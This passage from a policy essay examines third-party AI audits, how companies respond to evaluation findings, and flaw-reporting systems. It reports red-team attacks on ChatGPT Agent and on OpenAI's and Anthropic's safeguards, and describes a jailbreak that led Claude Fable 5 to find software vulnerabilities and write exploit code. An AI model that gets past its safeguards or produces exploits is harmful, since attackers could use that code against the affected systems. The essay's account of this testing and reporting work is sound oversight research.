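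New York's experience with Local Law 144 is some evidence against the view that standards must come first. The law had a precise measure from the start of enforcement, and the employers that complied found auditors to apply it. It failed mostly because employers could decide that it did not apply to them and the city hardly checked.

The best approach is probably to pass the audit requirement early and delay its start, as Illinois has done. Companies and auditors there have about 18 months between the signing and the first audits, and California's working groups could use that time to write standards that Illinois auditors could adopt. Under the accord, companies had only three months after the signing to hire an auditor, and there were no agreed qualifications for auditors, so some companies may hire whoever is available.

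Laws and agreements can require auditors to disclose what they examined, what access they had, who paid and what the company removed, even if nobody agrees yet on how safe a model should be. If there are still no accepted standards in January 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to choose their own methods, but they will have to describe them in a report that the company must publish, at least in redacted form.

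## What companies do with the findings

An audit report can accurately describe a dangerous flaw without leading to any change. Someone has to tell the company about the flaw, the company has to repair it, and someone should then check that the repair works. If the flaw is serious, the company may also need to delay or withdraw the model in the meantime.

Companies can skip most of these steps, and even their promises to allow outside testing are often conditional. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind commit to outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI commits to it "when available and feasible".

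| Step | Who usually decides | When it is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the company | The person who found the flaw | When a contract or a contest's rules require it |
| Repairing the flaw | The company | When the flaw breaks a law or a government demands a repair |
| Retesting | The company | Rarely, except to keep certain voluntary certificates |
| Publishing the finding | The company and the evaluator | In Illinois audits from 2028 and the EU's yearly audits of large platforms |
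| Delaying or withdrawing the model | The company | When a government demands it |

Few governments have a standing power to require companies to fix problems in their AI models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company reduce the risks of a general-purpose model, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a company that does not comply. Auditors in Illinois will be able to recommend improvements but not order them.

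Inside companies, too, safety frameworks sometimes leave it unclear who has the authority to decide, as the Future of Life Institute found.

### How often companies respond in public

The best evidence on how often companies act on findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper that argued for giving auditors more than query access.

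The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, but many were not adverse or did not concern a particular company. The researchers kept 211 adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

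The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings (86%).

Using the companies' own frameworks as the standard makes it harder for them to dismiss the findings as unimportant. But it probably also excludes harms that those frameworks mostly leave out, such as flattery, so the study provides little evidence of how companies respond to those harms.

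Policymakers did not do much better. Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 (about 19%) had some documented policy uptake, and only one case involved binding action.

The study also compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies could respond more consistently if formal arrangements inspired by those industries covered access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that frontier companies currently largely control the whole process, including how people interpret the results.

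An investigative body can have some influence even if it cannot order changes. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can only make recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to any that the board sends to the department. AI evaluators cannot count on a reply. A similar duty to answer every significant finding and explain any refusal would take companies little effort and would show which findings they had ignored.

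### Fixes that outsiders cannot see

The main weakness of the 86% figure is that it counts flaws a company fixed privately, or fixed without crediting the finding, the same as flaws the company ignored. Companies can have good reasons for keeping quiet, such as the risk that describing a fix might help attackers get around it. General improvements in training may also remove a flaw from a new model, and then nobody at the company may know which outside finding, if any, the improvements addressed.

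Nobody knows how many of the 154 findings companies fixed privately. If they fixed at least 65 of them, or 42%, then most of the 179 findings have been fixed. That is quite possible, so the study cannot show that companies leave most significant flaws unrepaired.

The sample could also make companies look less responsive than they are, because it includes only published reports and may miss flaws that testers reported privately and companies fixed before anyone wrote about them. On the other hand, a response could count as specific and proportionate and still fail in practice.

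The study's conclusion is more cautious than its headline number: there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways that outsiders can attribute and verify. This holds even if companies fix some problems privately, because customers then cannot tell whether the product is safe and rival companies cannot learn from the fix. Even when a company announces a fix, outsiders may have to rely on the company's account, as with the flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring that METR helped find but has not retested.

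Researchers could settle some cases by rerunning the original tests on current models. If a model failed, that would show the problem was still there. A pass would be less conclusive, because the company might not have acted on the finding and the model might still fail a slightly different test.

Evaluators inside a company could also check its records. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had promised in September. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to give evaluators full editorial control and let them say where they disagree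 with one another or with the company's staff. If companies agreed, readers would at least learn of findings that the company disputed.

### Outside findings that led to repairs

Companies have sometimes acted on findings very quickly. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two new vulnerabilities CAISI found. In some circumstances, the vulnerabilities could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

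CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, it found a way to exploit them that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about the exploit. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, OpenAI would have had much less reason to hurry.

From May to August 2025, Britain's AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between attacks. The two teams met about once a week. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, getting past the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings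 that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack succeeded.

While testing Anthropic's classifiers, government testers at CAISI and AISI developed a technique that worked across many harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than blocking only that technique.

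These accounts come from the companies, which selected the successes they describe. They show that outside testing can improve a product, but the conditions were unusually good. The testers were government specialists with deep access and regular contact with the engineers, and the flaws had technical fixes. It is less clear what would count as a fix when auditors question a company's judgment, as METR did in suggesting that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. The company could change its mind or simply disagree.

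### When the government stepped in

Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 after an outside finding. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's safeguards, and it then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of the researchers' report, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and the more tightly controlled Mythos 5.

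The order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-citizen staff. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check everyone's nationality, the company disabled both models for all customers (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

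In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and that CAISI had also carried out tests. The figure does not cover techniques that people may discover later. The safeguards also hinder legitimate security work, because Anthropic deliberately set them to block a large share of low-risk requests.

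Anthropic thought the order was disproportionate. It said that the issue was narrow, that the behaviour involved only routine defensive work, and that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls in this way.

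The government had enough power to get a repair and a retest within three weeks, which few outside evaluators could have done. But export controls are poorly suited to this. They restricted people by nationality, which had nothing to do with the flaw. Customers also lost access before the government had publicly explained how serious the problem was or what would count as fixing it. An order to repair a specific flaw by a set date, with published reasons and a right of appeal, would have been much easier to defend.

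Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating such bypasses, on which it is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners, according to GovCon Wire. The scale has five levels, from 0 to 4, and combines scores for four questions:

- How far does the bypass take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of task does it work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into a working attack?
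- How easily could an attacker discover it?

A bypass that gives attackers nothing new is rated 0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the scores set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been severe, but one that let a model find it today would be rated 0 because every security scanner can already do so.

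A shared scale could have helped in June by making both sides say exactly where they disagreed. But it compares each bypass with tools already available, so the same ability will tend to score lower as rival models catch up, even though attackers will be able to do more damage overall. It also covers only cybersecurity. Companies facing an order to withdraw a product would also benefit from low scores.

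### Getting a report to the right companies

Most people who find a flaw do not have Amazon's influence and may not even know whom to tell. In 2025, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and colleagues proposed a standard report, legal protection for people who test in good faith, and a central system for sending reports to every affected company. They based the proposal on how software companies handle security flaws.

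In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know which reporting routes existed. To identify the model, most forms asked only for its name, although a developer may also need to know the exact version and whether the person used it through a website, an app or another company's product.

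There was also little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. A researcher who finds a technique that works on five companies' models may currently have to fill in five different forms. If the researcher reports it to only one company, the other four may remain exposed, because that company has little commercial reason to warn its rivals.

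With FLARE-AI, a tool built by Longpre and colleagues, someone who finds a flaw needs to file only one report. They first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, they leave the normal process and get guidance on the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence can be illegal. Other reporters fill in six required fields and can add more detail. The tool then creates a report that computers can sort, suggests recipients, and lets the reporter choose from dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

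The tool does not store reports centrally by default, so attackers have no single collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. But sending a report to more organisations increases the chance of a leak. Large companies may also find it easier than small ones to connect their systems to the tool.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped design the reporting tool, and several organisations that took part have committed to connecting to it. Longpre and colleagues have tried prototypes with security researchers but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It does not file the reports that regulators may require, and companies can still ignore the reports they receive through it.

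Legal protection for researchers who test AI systems has also improved. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a February 2025 policy brief on seven leading developers, found that companies often blocked safety research through their terms of use or suspended researchers who reported flaws. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties, launched a standard promise of legal protection that organisations can make to people who test their AI systems in good faith. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne wants companies to extend similar protection to research on AI safety and unintended behaviour, which may not count as security research.

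The promise protects researchers only from organisations that adopt it. Someone who finds a technique that works on five companies' models would therefore need to check all five policies before testing further, and could still lose an account at any company that had not made the promise.
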